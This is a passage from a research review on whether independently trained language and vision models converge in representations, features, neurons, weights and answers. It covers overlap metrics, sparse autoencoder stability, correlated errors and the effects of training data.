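After calibration, spanning-tree overlap also grew with model capability. Across the 204 pairs of vision and language models, it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with neighbour overlap. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

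weight = exp(−|ln(length in A / length in B)| / τ)

Here τ sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. A stricter setting is bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened their growth with capability, for both neighbours and spanning trees, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are connected, locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

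Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. Every spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour. In the four-point example, two of the three links are of this kind, and only the link from 1 to 10 reflects the wider arrangement. In the models they tested, about 88% of the shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this match grew with model size, so spanning-tree overlap is weak evidence that global agreement grows.

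### Directions between inputs

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* instead tests whether the step from one input to another points in the same direction in two models. The method reduces each model's representations to a common number of dimensions, equalises the variance of those dimensions, and fits a single Procrustes rotation on one set of inputs. It then measures the cosine similarity between corresponding steps on other inputs.

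The study covered 25 vision models and 19 language models. Each concept's representation was an average over many examples. Steps between concepts, such as from "cat" to "dog", had an average similarity of 0.91 between language models, 0.73 between vision models and 0.49 between language and vision models. For single images and captions, the figures were 0.73, 0.45 and 0.31. Networks with random weights scored near zero. Similarity also increased with model size, which agrees with the Platonic hypothesis.

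The researchers stress that the positions of the concepts themselves matched less well, with a similarity of only 0.36 between language models. But much of this contrast may come from their method. They added each model's average vector back before comparing positions, and this average cancels when one position is subtracted from another to get the step between them. If they had left the positions centred, the two scores would usually be close, so comparing steps may reveal little that comparing centred positions would miss.

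The researchers also didn't compute neighbour overlap or CKA on the same models, so the study doesn't show whether models still agree in direction where their neighbour overlap is low. They say the largest current systems are untested.

### Language models compared with each other

Most of the dispute concerns images and text, so it is less relevant to whether two language models grow more alike. The available comparisons suggest much closer agreement between language models. In the ImageNet test, six language models given the same captions ordered the photographs within each class almost identically, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 across families.

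*Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters from different developers. Four were transformers, and the fifth was Mamba, a running-memory model. For each pair of models, the study measured how often a text had the same nearest neighbour in both. The average was 32% in one set of 160 short texts and 41% in another, against 0.6% by chance. Pairs that included Mamba had lower agreement, but it was still far above chance.

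The rank correlation between two models' distances was highest at the embedding layer, fell to between 0.33 and 0.45 in the middle layers, and rose to 0.64 to 0.65 at the last layer. The embedding layer comes before the models do any processing, and agreement is high there because the same words appear in the same texts. High agreement in the earliest layers is therefore not evidence that models process text in the same way.

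The study also shows why scores need a baseline. When the researchers averaged texts by category, such as questions or source code, the models' agreement on which categories are similar was 0.91. It fell to 0.81 without code and foreign-language text, which every model placed far from everything else. Randomly assigned categories still gave an average of 0.63, because the groups differed in simple properties such as word length. Gabriel and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on individual texts.

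All five models were about the same size, so the comparison can't test whether agreement grows with scale. The researchers also wrote the test texts themselves.

### Shared web text or a shared world

Two language models from different developers may learn similar representations because both have learned how the world works, or because both were trained on the same pages. Commercial models share sources such as Common Crawl, and Li and colleagues found that shared documents make small models more alike. A high similarity score between commercial models is therefore consistent with both explanations.

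The finding that similarity grows with scale has the same problem, because larger models usually train on more text. If two developers each take more documents from the same pool, they will have a larger share of them in common, as happened when the PolyPythias runs trained on more of the Pile. Larger models could therefore be more alike even if greater capability had no effect on similarity.

Comparing language models with vision models avoids part of this confound, since a model trained only on images has no documents in its training data. But the images and the text often come from the same websites, and people tend to photograph and write about the same subjects. Koepke and colleagues say that overlapping internet data should produce agreement on broad categories. The test may also favour language models that were trained on its captions, which come from Wikipedia, a common source of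 training text. Testing on newly written captions would remove that advantage.

The strongest agreement is between language models, where shared documents are hardest to rule out, and comparisons that avoid shared documents find weaker agreement. Monolingual models are partial evidence that agreement does not require shared documents, because they match after a rotation despite having almost no text in common. However, these models are small, and their corpora may still cover the same events.

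Training large models on separate documents would test whether shared pages cause the agreement. It wouldn't show that the models represent the world itself, because two random halves of the web contain the same errors and leave out the same obvious facts.

### Who holds which position

As of October 2026, the main positions on vision and language models are as follows.

| Researchers | Position | Main difficulty |
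|---|---|---|
| Huh and colleagues | Models converge on a shared statistical model of reality | Overlap was at most 0.16, and shared data may explain part of it |
| Gröger and colleagues | Models converge on local neighbours, not on global geometry | The loss of the global trend may depend on the search over layers |
| Koepke and colleagues | Models share broad categories, with no evidence of full convergence | Overlap falls partly because larger collections test finer detail |
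| You and colleagues | Models converge on which items are connected, locally and globally | Most shared links in the global measure are nearest-neighbour links |
| Shi and colleagues | The studies conflict because they test different kinds of agreement, and global convergence is unresolved | Some trends rest on three model sizes or reverse with preprocessing |
| *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* | Models share the directions between inputs | Removing each model's average may account for much of the advantage |

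These researchers agree that vision and language models match better than chance, and none claims that current models have identical representations. They disagree about how much of the match grows with capability and whether agreement on neighbours or broad categories counts as convergence.

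## Do independently trained models share individual neurons, features or weights?

Two models can have matching geometry without sharing any individual part, because a rotation preserves distances but changes coordinates. Researchers have therefore also compared individual parts across models, starting with single neurons.

### Neurons that recur across seeds

Here, a neuron is one inner unit of a feed-forward block. Neurons can't be freely rotated the way hidden states can, so they are the most likely place to find single coordinates that separately trained models share.

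Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random seeds. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and, for each neuron in one model, found the neuron in each other model whose activity correlated with it most strongly. Some correlation arises by chance among tens of thousands of candidates, so they computed a baseline by repeating the search after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four models, exceeded the average baseline by more than 0.5.

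In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%, compared with 4.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia-160M has the same depth and width as the smallest GPT-2, so size can't be the whole explanation. The researchers compared models with the same architecture and data to make matches as likely as possible, so models trained on different text would probably share even fewer neurons.

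Universal neurons usually had a clear role. Some responded to a single word or letter, others to a comma in the previous token or to places in Canada. Some acted directly on the output, for example by raising the probability of numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are often years. Although most individual neurons had no close match in the other models, these output roles occurred at similar depths in all five. Neurons that raise the probability of a group of tokens became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that lower it were concentrated at the very end.

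*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracked universal neurons in the smallest GPT-2 during training. Their share rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through to 5.7% three quarters of the way through, and more than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The share depends heavily on the cutoff for counting a neuron as universal. At the last checkpoint, it was 11.3% with a cutoff of 0.4 and 2.4% with 0.6.

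Nandan and colleagues also set the output of universal neurons to zero and found that this changed the model's predictions much more than zeroing other neurons. They describe the comparison as removing all the other neurons, which would be about 94% of the total. Removing that many would almost certainly change the predictions a lot, so the comparison group was probably smaller, and its size matters for interpreting the result. Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons also tend to have large weights, so removing one should have a larger effect for that reason alone.

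### Extracting and matching features

One reason so few neurons match is that many respond to several unrelated things. If one model spreads its response to legal language over fifty neurons, another can spread it over a different combination. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such responses as separate features. It converts a hidden state h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

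z = TopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b_enc and b_dec to bring ĥ as close as possible to h. Each feature is a column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's representation space. A typical autoencoder for GPT-2 has 16,384 features and uses 64 of them to rebuild each hidden state of 768 numbers.

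An autoencoder's features have no natural order, so researchers have to pair them before comparing two autoencoders. If both autoencoders were trained on the same language model, their feature directions lie in the same space, and researchers can pair features by cosine similarity. If they were trained on different language models, the directions are in different coordinates, so researchers instead run both models on the same text and pair features that are active on the same tokens.

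In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Lan, Torr and colleagues used the second method on pairs of models with the same tokenizer. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs with no keyword in common among their most activating tokens, and cases where several features had the same partner. Usually about 20% of the feature pairs remained.

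They then tested whether the paired features were arranged alike in the two models. Between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, two Google models, the mean canonical correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings, so a linear map connects much of the two arrangements. The distances between features matched only weakly across the two models, with a correlation of 0.195, though random pairings scored below 0.001.

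These scores cover only the pairs that passed the filters, and removing punctuation and similar tokens raised them considerably. The study also compared only models from the same family. The two Pythia models, for example, were both trained on the Pile, so the study doesn't test whether models trained on separate data learn the same features.

The seed controls in this study vary the autoencoder's seed, not the language model's. Two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia-70M model with different seeds had an average similarity of 0.376 at matching layers, where identical autoencoders would score 1. Two autoencoders trained with different seeds on a one-layer model of children's stories scored 0.94 after filtering. Lan and colleagues trained the Pythia autoencoders on 100 million tokens and suspect that this was too few to capture features well. The Gemma comparison used better-trained autoencoders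 and found more similarity between two different models than the Pythia autoencoders showed within one. A low score between two language models may therefore be due to the autoencoders rather than to differences between the models.

### Different features from the same model

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. They paired the features of the two autoencoders with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions (W_dec) and once with the encoder directions (W_enc), which determine when a feature becomes active. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine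 similarity of at least 0.7.

Autoencoders trained with different seeds shared only 42% of their features. Larger autoencoders, with about 131,000 features and trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. As more autoencoders were trained, the proportion of features found in only one of them fell slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight.

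Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic description of it predicted well when it would be active. The feature paired with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. So a feature can have a plausible description and still not reappear when another autoencoder is trained on the same language model.

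Training autoencoders on more text makes their features more reproducible, but reproducing features takes much more text than rebuilding hidden states well. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with a reference run on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even with 5 million tokens, the rebuilt hidden states preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference did. Autoencoders can therefore rebuild hidden states well with different features, much as models can make similar predictions with different hidden states.

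Cross-model studies therefore need to measure, as a baseline, how many features two autoencoders trained on the same model share. If they share 30%, finding a 30% overlap between two different models would be no evidence that the models differ.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

A feature that only one of two autoencoders learns may still lie in a subspace that both represent. Suppose a model uses a plane to represent a group of related properties. Any point in the plane can be written as a combination of the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), or of (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8). Two autoencoders could learn different pairs and have no matching features, even though both pairs span the same plane.

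In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (June 2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues reported evidence that this happens. They trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and varied only the seed. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

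About 52% of the features were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than the 30 to 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Gerasimov and colleagues required only the directions in W_dec to match and used smaller autoencoders on a different part of a different model.

Unstable features were active less often than stable ones, and their automatic descriptions more often involved word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

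The unstable features occupied roughly 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while the stable ones occupied about 620. Gerasimov and colleagues also tested whether the unstable features in different runs used the same dimensions. The main directions of the unstable features in one run explained nearly as much of the variation among the unstable features in a second run as the second run's own main directions did.

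This result is most informative when the comparison uses only a few directions. Any 460 of 768 dimensions would capture about 60% of the variation among evenly spread features, so some agreement between such large subspaces is unavoidable.

A synthetic test shows that the proposed mechanism can produce instability. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial hidden states from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 in almost every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They caution that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

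As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell, then levelled off at about 8%. Autoencoders that penalise the total activity of their features, instead of keeping a fixed number active, had almost no unstable features, and 81% of their features were stable. But they explained only 83% of the variation in the hidden states, compared with 89% for the main design.

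All 96 autoencoders were trained on activations from the same language model, so the subspace they share is not in itself evidence of similarity between language models. It does suggest that comparing subspaces between models would be more reliable than matching individual features.

### One set of features for several models

Researchers can train one autoencoder for several models instead of matching features afterwards. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) does this for four models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all four use the same numbered list of features. If feature 500 responds to a topic in one model, training encourages it to respond to that topic in the others.

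The shared features explained 80.3% of the variation in the models' hidden states on average, compared with 83.1% for separate autoencoders. Feature activity from one model could also rebuild another model's hidden states, explaining about 75% of their variation. The activity of a shared feature correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activity of features matched after separate training.

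Some of this agreement comes from the method, because training directly rewards features that can rebuild the other models' hidden states. Ognev and colleagues therefore claim only that a shared set of features can be learned for these models. Still, one set of features could hardly have reconstructed all four models' hidden states with so small a loss if the models had represented mostly different things.

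*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) uses trained adapters to convert the hidden states of four models into a common space, then trains a single autoencoder to learn features there, without labels for which model each state came from. When two models process the same input, about 24 of their 32 most active features are the same. The overlap is just as high for pairs that include OLMo, whose states were not used to train the autoencoder. Here too, part of the overlap comes from the adapters, so the result supports shared features only after the models' states have been converted into a common space.

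### Comparing weights

Weights are the hardest to compare because the order of the units is arbitrary. Suppose networks A and B both compute the absolute value of x by adding ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The units' incoming weights are 1 and −1 in A but −1 and 1 in B, so every incoming weight differs even though the networks compute the same function. If we average the two networks weight by weight, both incoming weights become zero and the averaged network outputs zero for every x. If we first swap B's units, the averaged network computes the absolute value.

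Reordering thus separates differences in numbering from differences in what the units do, and it can make two networks' weights suitable for averaging. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2023) developed this approach in *Git Re-Basin*, which also uses the Hungarian algorithm. But reordering can't create a close counterpart for a unit that lacks one, and Gurnee and colleagues found few close counterparts even between models trained on the same data. Theus and colleagues therefore also allow rotations and other invertible maps where the architecture permits them. With these, they found that the loss rose little along straight paths between the aligned weights of independently trained GPT-2 models, which shows that the weights are compatible but not necessarily equal.

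Models that start from the same initial weights don't need this alignment, because their units begin in the same order. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed a consequence of this in *Subliminal Learning*. They had a teacher model with a trait, such as a fondness for owls, generate sequences of numbers, then trained a student model on them. The student acquired the trait when the two models had the same or closely matched initialisations, but generally not otherwise.

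### Which parts can we expect to match?

The evidence for sharing is strongest for subspaces and for geometry after a linear conversion. It is weaker for single features, since even autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different ones, and weakest for neurons and weights. Two well-trained models will therefore probably distinguish many of the same things, but a particular neuron or feature in one may have no counterpart in the other.

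A better test of single features would be to train several autoencoders on each of several independently trained language models. If features matched as often across models as between autoencoders on the same model, the autoencoders alone could explain the remaining mismatch. Testing whether the training text matters would also require training some of the language models on disjoint halves of the data, which none of these feature studies did.

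## Do similar representations produce similar answers?

Two models can represent a question similarly and still answer it differently. Both might place "Is a whale a fish?" close to other questions about sea animals, while later layers turn that hidden state into "no" in one model and "yes" in the other. Two models can also give the same answers with different representations in earlier layers, because equal predictions constrain only the last hidden state. Showing that models have similar representations and showing that they give similar answers therefore require separate evidence.

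### Hidden states on easy and hard problems

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, 200 from each of four benchmarks covering school mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. For each problem, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

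The models' representations were more alike on problems that most of the models failed. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved and 0.830 on problems that at least ten solved. The gap was about the same when the researchers added two models with 70 and 72 billion parameters. They suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the prompt on hard problems, which would reduce the differences between models, but their evidence for this is only a correlation.

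The gap varied between benchmarks. It was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and 0.007 for everyday situations. In mathematics it reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The four gaps average only 0.02, compared with 0.067 for all the problems together. Part of the overall gap may therefore come from the hard and easy groups containing different proportions of each benchmark.

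Usama and Chang also found that CKA between two models was 0.906 on problems where the models gave the same answer and 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers. This suggests that similar hidden states don't lead to the same answer, but the comparison has the same weakness, because the two scores come from different sets of problems. A better test would keep the problems fixed and check whether pairs of models with more similar states also give more similar answers.

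*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports that when models interacted, those with more similar representations cooperated more and produced less novel responses, even after the researchers controlled for how similarly the models behaved. Similar representations may therefore affect behaviour, but an association can't show that they do.

The claim that models agree most where they fail is also uncertain. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) scores each sentence separately and finds that language models agree most on predictable sentences. But the correlation was weak, at 0.19 after controlling for word frequency and meaning, and a predictable sentence isn't the same as an easy problem.

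### Before and after the "decision"

Usama and Chang split each model's layers at the point where a probe can first predict better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. Average CKA was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode inputs in similar ways but produce outputs differently.

The split shows when correctness becomes readable, which may not be when the model settles on an answer. The low score for later layers is also hard to reconcile with the paper's average CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, and it contrasts with the results of Roeder and colleagues and of Gabriel and colleagues, who found that agreement rises towards the output. So it's unclear whether similarity is generally confined to the early part of the network.

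### Why untrained networks score so high

Usama and Chang gave the 800 problems to networks with random weights. The average CKA between these networks was 0.864, compared with 0.612 between trained models. Neighbour overlap was also higher for the untrained networks, at 0.592 compared with 0.435.

An untrained network has learned nothing, but it still retains some of the structure of its inputs. Multiplying vectors by a large random matrix roughly preserves the angles between them, so prompts with the same words or format tend to stay close together. Two untrained networks can therefore preserve much the same similarities between prompts, and CKA compares those similarities.

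Two models can get a high CKA score more easily here because prompts from the four benchmarks look different. Suppose that half the variation in each model's hidden states separates the four benchmarks, in three equally strong directions. The other half is spread evenly over 100 directions and is unrelated between the models. CKA squares the variances, which gives the three strong directions most of the weight. The score would be about 0.97, even if the models' representations of individual problems within each benchmark had nothing else in common.

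A raw CKA of 0.86 on these prompts is therefore no evidence that two models have learned the same things. Usama and Chang go further and conclude that training drives models apart. The lower score shows that the overall similarity structure of trained models matches less well from one model to another. But training may replace agreement about wording and format with agreement about meaning, and a single score can't separate these two kinds of agreement. The comparison also uses one average for each group, although the middle layers of trained models reach 0.944, which is above the average for untrained models.

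Translated sentences are a stricter test because they share few words, so untrained networks have less similarity to preserve. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on different languages scored well above networks with random weights. This is compatible with the new result because the baseline depends on the inputs as well as the networks. Null calibration, which shuffles the inputs, doesn't remove the problem either, because shuffling also destroys the similarities that come from wording.

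### Removing information about correctness

Usama and Chang then asked whether the models use the information they share. They trained a linear probe on one model to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied the probe to another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have scored 62.9%.

They next edited a model's hidden states to remove the directions the probe relied on, and only 1.5% of answers changed. That is about one answer, because the test used the five problems that all 14 models solved, which gives at most 70 trials. In a larger test, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, 5.5% of answers changed.

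The researchers call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that it is present but has almost no effect on the answer, but their experiment doesn't establish this. A probe that barely beats guessing may have missed most of the relevant information, and removing what it found would leave the rest in place. They also report no control that removes random directions, so we can't tell whether 5.5% is a small or large effect.

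Even a perfect probe would leave the argument incomplete, because it predicts whether the model will be right rather than identifying the content that determines its answer. A hidden state could indicate that a question about whales is easy, and removing that indication might not change the model's answer from "no". Zhou and colleagues tested content more directly by transferring facts between monolingual models, and their results suggest that models can use at least some of what they share.

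### Creative answers from models and people

Studies have found considerable agreement between different models' answers, especially on open-ended tasks. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave three creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different developers. The tests asked for unusual uses of an object, a chain of associated words, and ten words as unrelated as possible. The researchers converted each set of answers into a vector with a sentence-embedding model, then measured the distance between each pair of people and each pair of models. A distance of 0 means the vectors point in the same direction.

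| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associations | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people. Differences in answer length don't explain the narrow range, because the models' answers were still closer together than the people's when the researchers compared only one-word uses (0.708 against 0.850). Telling the models to be as novel as possible, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised the distance on the first test to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

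The sampling argument doesn't by itself predict such a narrow range. Suppose 30% of people would first suggest using a book as a doorstop. Two people would both suggest it 9% of the time, and so would two models that had learned these probabilities exactly and sampled from them. If each model always gave the most common answer, they would agree every time. Models can therefore learn the full range of answers people give and still produce only a few of them.

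In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot and collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. Average cosine similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a request typically came from about eight models.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request are when they express different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) estimated this from the answers of 43 of the original study's models. Pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety. That share is two to three times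 as high, but both answers in each pair came from the same model, so the excess is mainly evidence that each model repeats itself.

Schaeffer and colleagues' labels of the ideas are more informative about agreement between models. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 43 models compared it to a river in 90% of their answers. This isn't a typical case, because time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tested on a newer set of models. The river is also an old human metaphor for time, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

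*Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared models with human readers on a different task, marking sentences in documents. In a typical document, each reader or model marked 14 of 70 sentences. Two models had 8.7 choices in common and two readers had 4.1, while random choices would share 2.8. After correction for sentence position and length, agreement was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026. The size of the gap between models and readers depended on the procedure, but models agreed with each other more than readers did under every version that could still detect a difference.

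### The same wrong answers

Accurate models must agree on many factual questions because they give the right answer, so their wrong answers are a better test of whether they respond alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models that were both wrong chose the same answer. On one leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they were choosing wrong answers at random. On the other, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

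Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but accuracy mattered more. On the second leaderboard, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the others 15% each, two independent models that both answer wrongly will choose the same option 53.5% of the time. Errors in the answer key could also explain part of the link between agreement and accuracy. If the key is wrong for 2% of questions and models answer these correctly, these questions make up 4% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 50%, but 20% for one that scores 90%.

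Shared errors matter in practice, whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. But models don't always make the same errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On some, every model chose the same answer, but on others their choices were no more clustered than random guesses.

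### Pretraining, tuning or copying

Wenger suggested in an article from Duke University that commercial models give similar answers because they learn from the same internet text with the same goal. Instruction tuning, in which developers train a model further on examples of requests and good answers, may also be a cause. Different developers may use similar examples, or answers written by other companies' models.

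*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) compared stages of tuning in four models from two families, using Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests. Answers from the same model were already very similar after instruction tuning, and later training on human preferences and checkable tasks made them only slightly more similar. This rules out the later stages as the main cause of the similarity, but not instruction tuning.

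The researchers asked base models, which have had no such tuning, to complete a metaphor. The completions were varied, but less so when the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", as a chatbot's answer might. The table shows each model's most common comparison with that opening.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
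| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

Base models can therefore give a narrow range of answers without instruction tuning. But a model that often repeats an answer doesn't necessarily give the same answer as other models. The most common comparison for doubt was the same in all three models, as was the most common one for language. For time, Llama's differed from the one the other two shared, and for nostalgia all three were different.

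Fortier and colleagues also tuned the Llama base model on about 1,000 examples. Adding one metaphor that used the model's favourite comparison raised that comparison's share to between 48 and 92%, depending on the topic. Adding one example that compared time to a sandwich had no such effect. They conclude that tuning amplifies preferences but doesn't introduce them, though in their follow-up the model learned an implausible comparison after five to seven copies of the example. Commercial tuning sets are far larger and could repeat a phrase many more times.

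Fortier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which tuned models gave less varied answers than base models. This fits their own results if pretraining supplies the preferences and tuning makes models express them more consistently. But their experiments cover only five metaphor topics, and they didn't examine the pretraining text beyond a preliminary check, in which a comparison's frequency wasn't enough to predict whether a model would favour it.

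The effect of training on other models' outputs is harder to isolate, because chatbot answers can also enter the pretraining text. Fortier and colleagues suggest that such text may explain why Qwen3 needed less prompting to give uniform answers. Jiang and colleagues list this contamination as a possible cause of agreement between different developers' models, but they didn't test it. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no public link between the two models, and the figure alone can't show whether one learned from the other or both came from a common source.

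Training one model to copy another's outputs can also make their answers more alike than their representations, as in the distillation experiments by Nielsen and colleagues. To separate the causes, researchers could tune base models trained on separate text with the same examples, and tune copies of one base model with different examples. Human-written examples would keep other models' answers out of the tuning data, but researchers would also need to check the pretraining text for them.

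## When do differences in the training population make models diverge?

The converse of the sampling argument is that two models trained on different populations should keep making different predictions, however much text they are trained on. Whether their hidden states also differ depends on how the populations differ.

### A gap that more text doesn't close

Suppose "bank" follows "the" 2% of the time in a general newspaper and 8% of the time in a business newspaper. The table shows the typical difference, in percentage points, between two models that estimate this probability by counting.

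| Occurrences of "the" in each sample | Two samples of the general newspaper | Two samples of the business newspaper | One sample of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 6.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 6.0 |

With 100 occurrences, sampling error could explain much of the difference between the newspapers. With a million, the difference is still 6 points, but that is about 150 times the typical difference between two samples of the business newspaper.

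A longer context can close the gap, however. Suppose "bank" follows "the" 10% of the time in passages about finance and never in other passages. If finance passages supply 20% of the occurrences of "the" in the general newspaper and 80% in the business newspaper, "bank" follows "the" 2% of the time overall in the general newspaper and 8% in the business newspaper. Once the preceding sentences show that a passage is about finance, both models should give "bank" a probability of 10% after "the". A gap remains after a long context only if the two newspapers continue the same text differently, for example if one usually writes "the bank" where the other writes "the lender".

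### Frequency, content and absence

A difference in how often words occur should change outputs more than geometry. The odds of "bank" are 2 to 98 in one newspaper and 8 to 92 in the other, so they are 4.26 times as high in the business newspaper. Imagine that this ratio held after every context and that nothing else differed. The log-odds of "bank" against any other word would then be higher by the same amount, ln 4.26 or about 1.45, in every context. If we add this constant to the equations in the linear identifiability proof, the last hidden states of two models that fit their populations exactly satisfy

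f₂(x) = M f₁(x) + c

where M is an invertible matrix and c is a fixed shift. The predictions differ, but a linear map and a shift still connect the representations. Real differences in frequency are less uniform. They also affect learning, because a model with few examples of a topic may represent it in less detail.

Two populations can also mention the same people equally often but make different claims about them. If a general is praised in one corpus and condemned in the other, the models should describe him differently however much text they are trained on. His name may also lie near those of national heroes in one model and near those of war criminals in the other. But most other names should keep roughly the same neighbours, so an average similarity score could hide the change. If ten names out of 1,000 had entirely new neighbours, the average neighbour overlap would typically fall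 by only a few percentage points.

If a topic is missing from one model's training corpus, that model should differ from the others in both its outputs and the geometry of its representations. Text written before 1913 contains nothing about television broadcasts, so a model trained only on such text, however much of it there is, has no examples of how "television" relates to "studio" or "advertising". It still computes a hidden state for the word, but that state depends on the fragments the word is split into and the surrounding text.

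### Different domains under one recipe

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) provides the closest available comparison between random samples of one source and different sources. Kim, Chung and colleagues drew five random samples of 8.5 billion tokens from each of three collections of English web text (C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu) and one from a fourth, OpenWebText. They trained a 400-million-parameter model from scratch on each sample, using the same training recipe. Models trained on different samples of the same collection differed little in test accuracy. Accuracy varied between collections, depending on how well their word frequencies matched those of each test.

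The researchers measured this match with the unigram cross-entropy

UCE = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

where Q(w) is the frequency of word w in the test and P(w) is its frequency in the training collection. The sum runs over all words in the test. If a word is half as common in one collection as in another, each occurrence of it in the test adds one more bit in the first collection. A lower total means a better match.

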